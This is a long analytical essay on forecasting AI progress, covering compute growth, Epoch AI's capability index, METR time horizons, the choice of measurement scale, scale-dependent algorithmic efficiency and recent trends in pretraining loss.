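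The year 2023 is an unusual baseline because sales of Nvidia's H100 chip surged after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Epoch AI sees some signs of further slowing since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before sales of Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of chips.

If compute kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the index would still rise in a straight line, but more slowly. In the first worked example, compute grew fourfold a year and the index gained 15 points a year. With the slower compute growth, that gain would fall to about 12 points if efficiency kept growing as before, or to about 10 if efficiency growth slowed in proportion, as Whitfill and colleagues' model implies.

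Leading developers' computing power has so far grown faster than the industry's. OpenAI's data centres used about 0.2 gigawatts of power at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later, according to Epoch AI. Chips also improved, so OpenAI's computing power grew faster than its electricity use, and Epoch AI estimates that it grew about fourfold in each of those years. The world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, so OpenAI's share rose, which can't continue indefinitely. A company that started with a tenth of the world's AI compute would own all of it in just under five years if its compute grew fourfold a year and the world's grew 2.5-fold.

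Money could become a limit sooner. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June 2026 that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. After that, they would have to draw on savings, borrow or raise money from investors to keep expanding.

The capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in one year, compared with 2.6-fold growth in computing capacity (Li, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*). Developers can therefore run more AI researchers than chip sales suggest, but these gains help with experiments only where the experiments consist of running models.

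Training data may also run short. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that after 2028 the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. In mathematics and coding, developers already get around this by training models on their own attempts, using automatic checks. Such checks are harder to build in fields like biology, where feedback is slow and expensive.

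Whitfill and colleagues calculated how much a compute slowdown would delay growth in the time horizon. They used OpenAI's projection of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. With that slowdown, AI would complete one-month tasks with 50% success in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the old trend implies. At 80% success, the delay would be seven years.

Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow years. If the growth rate halved at the start of 2028, a milestone due one year later would arrive a year late, and one due four years later would arrive four years late. Diminishing returns lengthen these delays. When the researchers allowed each doubling of compute to add less to the horizon than the last, the projected delay for one-week tasks rose from two years to seven.

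The projected dates already look too late. They assume a seven-month doubling time for horizons, but Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours by May 2026. With METR's more recent doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon would reach a working month, about 167 hours, in mid-2027. The projected slowdown would come too late to delay that milestone, though it could still delay harder ones. The calculation of the delay also leaves out any contribution from AI researchers, which could offset some of it.

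### The argument from S-curves

People often argue more simply that AI progress must eventually flatten into an S-curve because no exponential lasts forever. The blogger Scott Alexander accepts this in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), but replies that the argument can't be used to predict when the flattening will start.

Forecasters have often predicted slowdowns too early. Alexander's examples include United Nations projections that falling birth rates were about to level off and repeated forecasts that solar installations would stop accelerating. In early 2026, a Wharton team fitted curves to METR's time horizons and predicted a slowdown, but the next model's result contradicted the forecast.

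When one technology reaches its limits, another can also replace it. The airspeed record kept rising as engineers moved from propellers to several generations of jet engine, then stopped at about 3,500 kilometres an hour because nobody had enough reason to build a faster plane. Reasoning models may have given AI a new source of growth in 2024, as jet engines did for airspeed.

For people who distrust every detailed model of AI progress, Alexander suggests Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that a trend will probably last about as long again as it already has. In his version, a trend that has lasted T years has an s/(T + s) chance of ending within the next s years. If the current era of AI began in 2019, T is 7, so the trend has a 22% chance of ending within two years and an even chance of lasting at least seven more.

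These numbers depend heavily on the starting date. If we apply the rule to the faster growth that began in September 2024, the chance that it ends within two years is almost 50%. We also can't tell from the rule whether growth will speed up or slow down when the trend ends. Alexander recommends it only as a default for people who know nothing about the causes of a trend. Chip sales, company finances and the returns to research are all partly known, so they deserve more weight than Lindy's law or the fact that exponentials end.

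### People and organisations

Some sceptics argue that people and organisations will limit how fast AI's capability grows, or how fast AI changes the rest of society. These are separate claims, because capability could grow explosively in a few companies while hospitals and courts changed slowly.

Responding to a chart of how much research work Anthropic delegates to AI, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that delegating tasks is very different from automating the whole process, and that neither guarantees faster progress. He expects AI to take over any task that people can specify well, leaving people with the work between tasks, which is hard to formalise but still essential. People would then remain a bottleneck even if AI did every task they could specify.

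Narayanan's main precedent is software engineering. In many teams AI now writes nearly all the code, yet those teams release software only moderately faster, with unclear benefits for users. He also worries that researchers who use similar models will pursue similar ideas. In the growth equations, this extra duplication would lower λ, so each increase in research effort would bring less progress.

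AI companies are at least adopting their own tools very quickly. According to Chan and colleagues, AI's share of approved code at Anthropic rose from low single digits to more than 80% between January 2025 and May 2026. Between March and August 2026, the share of research and development that AI did with only broad human oversight rose from 1% to 26%. These figures weaken the idea that habits and procedures will delay automation inside AI companies by decades. But they measure how much work AI does, not how much faster research advances, so they don't address Narayanan's point.

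Naam also argues that real AI research is harder than benchmarks suggest, that keeping up the current pace takes exponentially more resources, and that better AI may be needed just to maintain that pace. In the worked example, if compute growth falls from fourfold to 2.5-fold a year, algorithmic efficiency has to grow 4.8-fold a year instead of threefold to keep the index rising by 15 points. AI could therefore contribute a lot to research without making the index rise any faster than before.

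Naam estimates that the feedback loop is 5 to 10 times too weak to sustain itself, while the figures from Cunningham and colleagues imply that it is less than 2 times too weak. Naam acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same.

Steady growth could still bring enormous changes. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Smith (2026) doubts that AI safety discussions should centre on whether an explosion is near. When he published Naam's essay on his blog, he wrote that AI would probably soon be far better than people at most things even without an explosion.

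Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, apply the case for steady or slower growth to AI's effects on society. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of human and organisational change will do more to determine how fast society changes. Their position develops the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), in which Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society without being superintelligent agents.

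Medicine is one of their examples. AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. Suppose discovery takes five years and trials take eight. An AI that made discovery instant would cut the total from 13 years to eight, and a more capable AI could cut it no further unless trials also became faster. This is the same kind of ceiling as the one on research with fixed compute, but it limits how quickly patients benefit, not how quickly AI improves.

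Kapoor and colleagues do not treat such limits as permanent. They ask whether computer simulations could replace some drug testing and whether regulators could work differently.

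## Whether the choice of scale decides the shape

An index that rises in a straight line and a time horizon that grows exponentially can describe the same models, as the opening example showed. That example took the link from Epoch AI's data, but the link also follows from how researchers calculate the two measures.

### Two measures from nearly one formula

Epoch AI models benchmark scores as σ(α(S − D)), where S is the model's capability and D is the difficulty. METR uses the same formula for success on a task, with ln h in place of S and ln t in place of D, where h is the model's horizon and t is the time the task takes a human. METR publishes h, while Epoch AI publishes S, which corresponds to ln h.

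To convert one into the other, suppose that a task's difficulty in index points rises with the logarithm of human time:

D = u + v ln t

where u and v are constants. A model has an even chance on a task whose difficulty equals its capability, and the human time for that task is its horizon by definition. So

S = u + v ln h, or h = exp((S − u)/v)

Each doubling of the horizon takes v ln 2 index points, whatever the starting horizon. If the index gains s points a year, the horizon doubles every (v ln 2)/s years. So if the index rises linearly with time, the horizon grows exponentially, as long as v stays constant.

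This illustration assumes that the index gains 15.5 points a year, slightly more than Epoch AI's recent figure of 14. The table converts three of METR's doubling times.

| Doubling time of the horizon | Doublings a year | Index points per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 131 days (since 2023) | 2.8 | 5.6 |
| 110 days (second task suite) | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| 89 days (since 2024) | 4.1 | 3.8 |

All three are near the 5 points that Epoch AI observed when it launched the ECI. Much of the drop from 5.6 to 3.8 comes from using 15.5 points a year for every period, even though the index rose more slowly in 2023, so the drop is weaker evidence than it appears that doublings are getting easier. Ho and colleagues' average of 0.55 units a year is about 13 ECI points, and using it lowers the 5.6 to 4.7.

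If v really fell as tasks got longer, the horizon would grow superexponentially while the index stayed straight. *AI 2027* makes the same argument in other terms, that each doubling of the horizon takes fewer new skills than the last.

### How closely the measures agree

Ho and colleagues fitted the link on about 60% of the models that had both scores and checked it on the rest. With C as capability on their scale and the horizon in minutes, they got

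h = exp(3.69 C − 4.58)

The table applies this formula to three models and compares the results with METR's estimates.

| Model | Capability | Horizon from the formula | METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 4 minutes | about 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.22 | 37 minutes | about 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 3 hours 1 minute | 2 hours 17 minutes |

The prediction errors are large in hours but small relative to the 30-fold growth from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The combined index also predicts horizons better than most single benchmarks do. It accounts for 85% of the variation, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 benchmarks with enough data.

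The formula also predicts how the horizon grows with compute. Multiplying 3.69 by 0.168, the average slope of capability on compute, gives 0.62, so a 1% rise in training compute should lengthen the horizon by about 0.62%. Whitfill and colleagues estimated 0.45%. The slope for LLaMA 3.1, the only family in both studies, gives 0.44%. This near match is encouraging, but Whitfill and colleagues inferred most of their horizons from benchmark scores, so the two estimates aren't independent.

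Later fits look even tighter. Donahue (2026) related aggregate benchmark scores to the horizons of 14 reasoning-era models and explained 97.7% of the variation. Barry, in *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, used scores read off a chart of the AECI, Anthropic's version of the index, and explained more than 99%. Yet for Claude Mythos Preview, Donahue predicted a horizon of about 16 hours and Barry predicted 40. The gap is 1.3 doublings, or almost 7 index points at 5 points per doubling. Evidently, a fit that closely matches past models can still be far off for models just beyond them.

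METR's result was too uncertain to distinguish between the predictions, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. The 80% horizon was easier to measure, and METR's estimate of 3 hours 6 minutes was well below Barry's prediction of 5.5 hours. In *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI*, Barry points out that METR had tested an early version of the model, while the AECI score was for the version Anthropic launched. Barry also lowered the predictions in that post, to 34 hours at 50% and 4.6 hours at 80%, because Anthropic had apparently recalculated its scores from 11 evaluations instead of 25, which changed them all slightly.

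*BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) tested the underlying assumption that difficulty rises with the logarithm of human time. It estimated the difficulty of METR's tasks from which models passed and failed them, without using the human times. A straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time explained 81% of the variation, and each extra unit of difficulty went with 2.26 times as much human time. The assumption therefore holds well on average, but human time is a rough guide to the difficulty of any particular task.

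Nguyen and Fithian, who found that the rule fails between 2 and 30 minutes, also estimated each model's ability directly, on a scale that doesn't use hours. After they shifted and stretched that scale, their estimates almost matched the log horizons in METR's plot, and came closer to them than their own corrected horizons did. METR's plot may in effect be a capability index with its axis labeled in hours. Nguyen and Fithian add that the relationship between task length and difficulty isn't guaranteed to be straight for tasks longer than today's, where difficulty could again level off or rise steeply.

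### Order, distance and a true zero

Both charts show the same models. Whether one of them has the right axis depends on the kind of scale that capability has.

An ordinal scale only ranks things. Finishing positions in a race are ordinal, because the gap between first and second place can be a minute or an hour. An interval scale also has equal steps. The step from 10°C to 20°C is as large as the step from 20°C to 30°C, but 20°C isn't twice as hot as 10°C, because the zero is a convention. A ratio scale also has a true zero, so "twice as much" makes sense, as it does for length or for temperature in kelvins.

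The type of scale determines which claims about growth make sense. We need a ratio scale to say that capability doubled, and at least an interval scale to say that it rose in a straight line or sped up. On an ordinal scale we can say only that newer models are better, because we can rescale the scores in any way that preserves their order, and so give the curve almost any rising shape.

The table shows this for an invented index that gains 15 points a year. The second row converts the index to a horizon that doubles every 5 points. The third row takes the square root of the points gained since the start, a transformation chosen only because it bends the curve the other way.

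| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index | 130 | 145 | 160 | 175 | Straight |
| Horizon in minutes | 10 | 80 | 640 | 5,120 | Speeding up |
| Square root of points gained | 0 | 3.9 | 5.5 | 6.7 | Slowing down |

The models rank in the same order in all three rows. If we transform the difficulties in the same way and rewrite the S-curve to match, the formula predicts exactly the same scores as before, so we can't use benchmark data to choose between the rows. Epoch AI's version is simpler, which is a reason to prefer it, but its simplicity doesn't show that equal steps on its scale are equal steps in ability.

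The ranking of models is reasonably consistent across benchmarks. Epoch AI compared model rankings from 15 benchmarks and found an average correlation of 0.73 between pairs. The median correlation between a benchmark and the ECI was 0.90, though part of that agreement is because the index is built from the benchmarks.

### The argument that capability has no natural unit

Lewis (2026) takes the sceptical argument furthest in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*. The essay compares the ECI to IQ. Test designers space IQ scores to follow a bell curve, which makes the steps from 85 to 100 and from 130 to 145 equal by convention. The ECI's S-curve likewise makes a rise from 50% to 73% on any benchmark equal to a rise from 73% to 88%.

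Replacing the S-curve with one other shape for every benchmark would change little, as Lewis accepts. The more important assumption is that every benchmark's curve has the same shape, differing only in position and steepness. If tests of chess, science and coding could each have a differently shaped curve, the fit would recover only the order of the models, not the distances between them.

Equal steps in ECI have a narrow meaning. On a given benchmark, they multiply the expected ratio of right to wrong answers by the same factor, whether the model was weak or strong to begin with. Five more points multiply this ratio by 2.9 on a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope of 0.21, and by 1.5 on WeirdML. Lewis grants that a scale of this kind can have proper intervals, at least if all the tests are equally steep. But the scale would then measure how well models answer the questions, and ability at mathematics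 could be related to success on mathematics questions in many different ways.

Time horizons may not avoid this problem, even though hours have equal steps and a true zero. Lizka (2026), in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, distrusts most benchmark scores but counts METR's horizon among the measures with fairly natural units. Lewis replies that a natural unit for task length need not be a natural unit for capability. In the figures Lewis uses, METR estimated horizons of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6. If capability were proportional to the horizon, the upgrade from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would have added more capability than all previous progress combined.

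This seemingly absurd conclusion follows from any exponential trend and has little to do with these two models. Whenever a quantity more than doubles, the latest gain exceeds everything before it. The world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, so that year added twice as much as all earlier years combined, yet nobody thinks this makes computing power a bad unit. Lewis's example works only because most people already feel that Opus 4.6 was a modest improvement. It is a good reason not to read hours as amounts of intelligence, but it doesn't cast doubt on the claim that the horizon more than doubled.

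Lewis also offers an explanation for the exponential. The time people need may grow exponentially as a task gets harder for them. An adult can recall a times-table answer almost at once, but a question from a doctoral exam in mathematics could take the same adult weeks of study. If so, AI that improved by equal steps would have an exponentially growing horizon, and the curve's shape would come from how people's working times grow with difficulty. This fits the finding that human times vary by multiples, but it leaves open which quantity matters. Employers pay for hours, so hours may still be the better unit for estimating how much paid work AI can take over.

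*How to game the METR plot* takes this suspicion further, arguing that the exponential trend follows almost automatically from METR's S-curve. It shows that horizons can be derived from each model's overall accuracy alone. Lewis finds the same pattern, with each extra 6% of tasks solved roughly doubling the horizon. At that rate, going from solving none of the tasks to solving all of them takes about 17 doublings. That would raise the horizon from one second to 36 hours, which is close to the actual range of METR's tasks. The conversion from accuracy to horizon is therefore largely mechanical, but it doesn't explain the rise in accuracy, without which the horizon would not grow. It also doesn't explain why models that once managed only tasks of a few seconds now manage tasks of many hours.

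### An artefact that both measures could share

The index and the horizon both appear to speed up in 2024. Lewis thinks both may have been distorted in the same way, although people often take their agreement as confirmation of the speedup.

Reasoning models arrived in 2024, but so did many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, the kinds of work reasoning models do best. Lewis found that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. The tasks in METR's suite also change in kind as they get longer. Roughly the shortest quarter are single actions, and most of the rest are longer projects.

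Suppose, for illustration, that a project needs 20 steps and fails if any step fails. If a model improves from 95% to 98% on each step, its success rate on the project rises from 36% to 67%. If the fitted curve doesn't fully account for this compounding, steady improvement will appear to speed up once models reach such projects. METR's trend did steepen at about that point.

Lewis calls the evidence far from conclusive. The ECI fit gives each benchmark its own slope to correct for differences in sharpness, and that correction may have worked. Lewis also cites WeirdML, a less sharp benchmark that shows no acceleration, but one benchmark can differ for many reasons. A better test would score each model using only benchmarks that existed before it and check whether the speed-up still appears. Until then, the agreement between the index and the horizon is weaker evidence than agreement between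 two unrelated measures would be.

### What survives a change of scale

Changing an index's scale does not change the date of a milestone, such as the first time an AI fixes a certain bug without help. The date when a model first passes a given index level also stays the same under any increasing transformation. In Epoch AI's frontier data, GPT-5.5 Pro was the first model above 160, in April 2026, and it would still be first on the transformed scale. That date is uncertain by some weeks, because the interval for GPT-5.4 Pro, released seven weeks earlier, also includes 160. Lizka recommends milestones and time lags because they don't depend on the choice of scale. A reader can compare two developers by how many months one trails the other, without knowing how much capability an index point represents.

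Changing the scale also leaves forecast dates the same, as long as the forecaster transforms the whole curve. For example, the straight index and the exponential horizon in the table of three curves are the same forecast. Disagreements arise when people extend the simplest curve on their preferred chart. Someone who extends a straight line on a chart of hours expects far less progress than someone who does so on a chart of the index. The scale influences what looks like "no change", so a forecaster needs a reason, such as a model of the inputs, to expect one simple curve over another.

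Epoch AI says that slopes on the ECI have no absolute meaning, but that a change in slope shows that progress has sped up or slowed down. This is true if we only shift or stretch the scale, but not in general if we transform it nonlinearly, as the table of three curves shows.

A sudden break in a trend is more robust to a change of scale than a gradual bend. If g is a smooth increasing transformation of the index S, then by the chain rule the slope of the transformed curve is g′(S) times the original slope. S is the same just before and just after a break, so g′(S) cancels from the ratio of the two slopes. If the pace doubles overnight on the index, it therefore also doubles overnight under every such transformation. But a suitable g can straighten a trend that gets steeper over several years.

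This is less useful with real data. Frontier models come out weeks or months apart, so a sudden break and a quick bend look alike. The artefact Lewis proposes would also put a kink in the scale itself, but the cancellation requires a smooth scale. Epoch AI puts the 2024 acceleration at 90% on the ECI but only 40% on METR's horizon. These percentages would match if the logarithm of the horizon were exactly linear in the ECI, so the link may be imperfect, though noise could also explain the difference.

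Whether the feedback loop can sustain itself is largely unaffected by the choice of scale. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that a one-point gain in the index makes AI research 9% more productive, compared with the 15% needed for self-sustaining acceleration. If Epoch AI made its points twice as large, these figures would become 19% and 32%, and the loop would fall short by the same proportion. At 5 points per doubling of the horizon, each doubling makes research about 1.5 times as productive, but self-sustaining acceleration would require it to become twice as productive. The result depends on how much an improvement in algorithms speeds up the search for further improvements, and the index is only an intermediate step in calculating that.

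The choice of unit matters again when extrapolating, because expecting each future point to add another 9% assumes that points keep their value, which Lewis disputes. Measuring research speed directly avoids this assumption because it requires no capability index. Kwa (2026) starts from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa calculates that if each line was as good and as concise as before, coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' effective output. But lines of code are an awkward unit too, and some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

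Another option is to define progress by its inputs. For a forecasting exercise, METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) described a threefold acceleration as effective compute growing at three times its usual pace. This avoids index points, and effective compute is meant to have a true zero and meaningful ratios. But some participants seemed to understand the definition differently, and it works only if effective compute is a single measurable quantity.

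## Whether effective compute can be measured as one quantity

Effective compute, E = C × A, is a single quantity only if algorithmic efficiency, A, does not depend on physical compute, C. This means an algorithmic improvement must multiply effective compute by the same factor in small and large training runs. Many improvements roughly do, but others are scale-dependent, so their benefit grows with the size of the training run.

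Davidson illustrates this with made-up numbers for mixture of experts, a design in which a model uses only part of its network for each piece of text. The design might make training only 1.1 times as efficient in runs of 10^20 operations, but 4 times as efficient in runs of 10^25. Its efficiency gain can then be stated only for a given scale.

### How much past progress depended on scale

In 2024, before the benchmark study, Ho and other colleagues estimated that language-model methods had become 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to trace that gain to particular inventions. They replaced the modern components of a small Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, with older ones, one at a time. Each time, they measured how much more compute the model needed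 to reach the same pretraining loss, its average error in predicting unseen text.

Most components improved efficiency by less than a factor of 2. The separate gains multiply to 21.7, but a model with all the components was only 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the older type of network that Transformers replaced. So even at one scale, multipliers measured separately can overstate what the methods achieve together. Adding published estimates for mixture of experts, better data and better ways of splitting text into tokens brought the total to about 76, still nearly 300 times too small.

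The researchers found the missing factor when they varied the scale. They trained LSTMs and Transformers with between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one.

The usual formula for loss explains why such a gap can keep growing. Loss falls roughly as a power of compute:

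L = L∞ + B C^(−α)

L∞ is the floor, the loss that remains however much compute is used. B is a constant, and α sets how quickly the rest, called the reducible loss, shrinks as compute grows. If an old and a new method have the same floor and the same α, the new one multiplies effective compute by the same factor at every scale. If the floors are the same but the new method's exponent, α₂, is larger than the old method's, α₁, then the old method needs compute proportional to C^(α₂/α₁) to match the new one at compute C. The multiplier is then proportional to C^(α₂/α₁ − 1), which grows without limit as C increases.

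The exponent was almost the same for early and modern Transformers, but smaller for the LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues extended the fitted curves to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, their figure for 2023 training runs, and got this breakdown.

| Source of the gain | Multiplier | Share of the total (logarithmic) |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and amount of training text | 3.7 | 16% |
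| Improvements worth the same at every scale | 2.6 | 12% |
| All together | 3,360 | 100% |

The total is within a factor of 6.5 of the earlier estimate. For someone training with only 10^16 operations, the gain over the same period could be as little as 20-fold, less than the gain from better hardware.

Scale-dependence also makes the measured rate of progress depend on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. Their efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but it is always twice that of ordinary Transformers, so the growth rate relative to those is zero. The series involves no innovation from one model to the next, and all of the apparent 63% comes from the growth in compute.

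The study assumes that compute grows about 4.1-fold a year. The same relationship would give growth of 37% a year if compute grew 2.5-fold a year, and no growth if compute stopped growing. Under this relationship, the index's slope, b(g_C + g_A), does not split cleanly into a part from compute and a part from methods, because some of the growth in A comes from the growth in C.

The figure of 352 is uncertain because it is extrapolated from very small models to training runs many thousands of times larger, and a slight change in the LSTM's exponent would alter it greatly. Few researchers have tried to scale LSTMs well, so better settings might narrow the gap. The switch to Transformers can't have inflated the sixfold yearly saving that Ho and colleagues estimated from benchmark scores, since the models they studied all came later, but newer scale-dependent methods could have.

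### Measuring more often

Scale-dependence matters for the feedback loop because estimates of the returns ratio, r, are proportional to the measured growth of algorithmic efficiency. In a software-only explosion, the stock of chips would stay nearly fixed, so discoveries would not gain extra benefit from growing compute. Estimates of r from years when compute grew rapidly are therefore too high.

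Davidson accepts this but thinks the error is small in the figures that AI companies use internally. He guesses that they compare their newest methods with recent ones rather than decade-old ones, and training compute can't grow very much in so short a time.

In his made-up example, a company's training runs grew from 10^25 operations in 2025 to 3 × 10^25 in 2026, and its new methods gave a multiplier of about 3.3. To remove the effect of scale, the company would use its 2026 methods to train a smaller model with 10^25 operations. If the 2025 methods would have needed 2.5 × 10^25 operations to match this smaller model, the multiplier is 2.5.

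Whether that difference is small depends on how close r is to 1. Growth rates depend on logarithms, and ln 2.5 is about 76% of ln 3.3. With these invented numbers, an r of 1.39 would fall to about 1.06, and an r of 1.26 would fall to about 0.96, which is too low for growth to speed up.

If methods and compute both improve steadily, a company that compares methods every quarter overstates its yearly progress about a quarter as much as one that compares them once a year. Davidson's argument is sound for companies that compare methods this often, but it is less reassuring about the published estimates of r that use many years of historical data. Outsiders also don't know which companies make frequent comparisons, and Davidson asks companies to publish the comparison at fixed compute.

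### Reinforcement learning and computing at answer time

After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for completing tasks, and reasoning models use more compute for every answer. Much of the recent progress came from these later stages, which most efficiency estimates leave out.

The table combines pretraining losses with scores on Anthropic's AECI. The figures come from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on data that OpenAI and Anthropic released. The two companies' losses can't be compared because they are on different scales.

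| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o on Anthropic's index, with almost the same loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of this gain to reinforcement learning. The gap also appears on Epoch AI's index, where o3 scores 147. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower, so neither pretraining loss nor pretraining compute ranks these models correctly.

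At the illustrative rate of 6 index points per e-fold, 22 points correspond to a 39-fold increase in effective compute. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. At the same rate, a tenfold increase adds 14 points, close to the 15.5-point difference between GPT-4o and o1.

Reinforcement learning is a form of training, so its compute belongs in C. But adding it to pretraining compute assumes that an operation contributes as much in one as in the other. Suppose pretraining takes 100 units of compute and reinforcement learning takes 1. A developer can increase reinforcement learning 100-fold while total training compute only roughly doubles, from 101 to 200. If the model improves greatly, most of the gain will look like better algorithms. After that, reinforcement learning can't keep growing much faster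 than the total without crowding out pretraining, so part of the apparent progress in algorithms came from a one-time increase in reinforcement learning's share of compute.

Compute used at answer time doesn't count as training compute, but a developer can often raise a finished model's score by letting it work longer, so the model has a range of scores at one value of E. We can't use the historical record to separate the effects of heavier reinforcement learning, more computing at answer time and visible chains of reasoning, because all three arrived within a few months, as Epoch AI notes.

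The size of the final training run has also become a poor guide to capability. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 operations to train, and often far less. Some of these models advanced the frontier, although the plot by Ho and colleagues had already passed 10^26 in 2025. Anthropic still needs a great deal of compute to run experiments and generate training data, but the total for a single run doesn't include it.

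### Pretraining loss as a rival gauge

Measuring loss avoids having to estimate C and A separately, because more compute and better pretraining methods both lower it. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate" as the next one. The loss, also called log-perplexity, is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, averaged over every token in a test set. A loss of 0.91 corresponds to a typical probability of 40% for the correct token, and a loss of 0.76 to one of 47%.

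If effective compute takes the place of C in the power law, then

ln(L − L∞) = constant − α ln E

The capability index is also meant to be linear in ln E, so for pretraining the logarithm of reducible loss measures the same thing. Developers can measure this loss directly, without human timings or benchmarks that models eventually saturate.

Small improvements in loss take a lot of compute. With an exponent of 0.05, cutting the reducible loss by 10% takes (1/0.9)^(1/0.05), or about 8 times the compute. The exponents in the work of Gundlach and colleagues and the studies they cite range from 0.092 to 0.154, so the same cut would take 2 to 3 times the compute. With any of these exponents, if effective compute grows exponentially at a steady rate, the reducible loss falls by a fixed percentage each year, so the yearly fall should get smaller in absolute terms.

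Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, released the losses of OpenAI models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* to support a proposal that AI developers use loss as a shared measure for safety standards. Pachocki sees progress in prediction as the key to understanding progress in AI. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra reached 0.761, and an unreleased model from November 2026 reached 0.732.

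In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to these losses, excluding the unreleased model. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until a trend break in February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after it, about seven times as fast. 机器之心 gives METR's range for this speedup as roughly 4 to 10 times.

To convert these slopes into growth in effective compute, we need the exponent and the floor, and nobody outside OpenAI knows either for its test set. The table shows yearly growth in effective compute for several illustrative combinations of the two, starting from GPT-4o's loss of 0.904.

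| Exponent | Floor | Loss falls 0.022 in a year | Loss falls 0.156 in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 1.6-fold | 44-fold |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 3.1-fold | 17,000-fold |
| 0.093 | 0 | 1.3-fold | 8-fold |
| 0.093 | 0.5 | 1.8-fold | 190-fold |
| 0.154 | 0 | 1.2-fold | 3-fold |
| 0.154 | 0.5 | 1.4-fold | 24-fold |

The last column covers too wide a range for the recent losses alone to show how fast effective compute is growing. The third column is more informative because every value in it is below 4, while physical compute in the largest training runs has grown by a factor of 4 a year, even before counting better methods. Unless the floor is much closer to OpenAI's recent losses, the slow fall in loss before 2026 needs explaining as much as the fast fall since.

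### What the faster fall could mean

OpenAI's choice of which models to build probably explains part of the slow period. The blog post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) points out that OpenAI's pretraining loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Progress in those years came almost entirely from later training and the shift to reasoning. The exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model that reached 0.876 in February 2025. Measured from GPT-4.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, loss fell by about 0.07 a year, which is three times the earlier rate instead of seven. Some of the 2026 fall may therefore be due to OpenAI returning to bigger pretraining runs after a pause.

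Better algorithms probably also contribute. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded to Pachocki by publishing Anthropic's own losses. Kaplan credits rapid algorithmic progress with most of the recent growth in capability. Anthropic's losses support this, since they fell while Claude's training runs stayed modest in size.

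Anthropic's losses also fell faster in 2026, but the change was smaller. They fell by 0.02 a year between Claude 1 in March 2023 (0.313) and Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 (0.250), then by about 0.04 a year to 0.225 for an unreleased model in November. Because this comparison mixes released and unreleased models, even the doubling is approximate. Still, it suggests that the factor of seven partly reflects OpenAI's unusually slow earlier progress.

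Changes in training data are harder to rule out. OpenAI measured loss on its own code, and recent models train more heavily on code, so a model could improve more on this test than at predicting text in general. Whether better data counts as algorithmic efficiency depends on the definition, but data that merely resembles the test set would lower the loss without a matching gain in capability.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* provides some evidence against this worry. Ivanov measured the losses of 19 models with downloadable weights on web text, code and a mixture of other material, all newer than the models' training data. Losses on the three kinds of text were strongly correlated, and using one instead of another hardly changed the results. This makes a distortion specific to code less likely, though Ivanov didn't test OpenAI's models or its private code.

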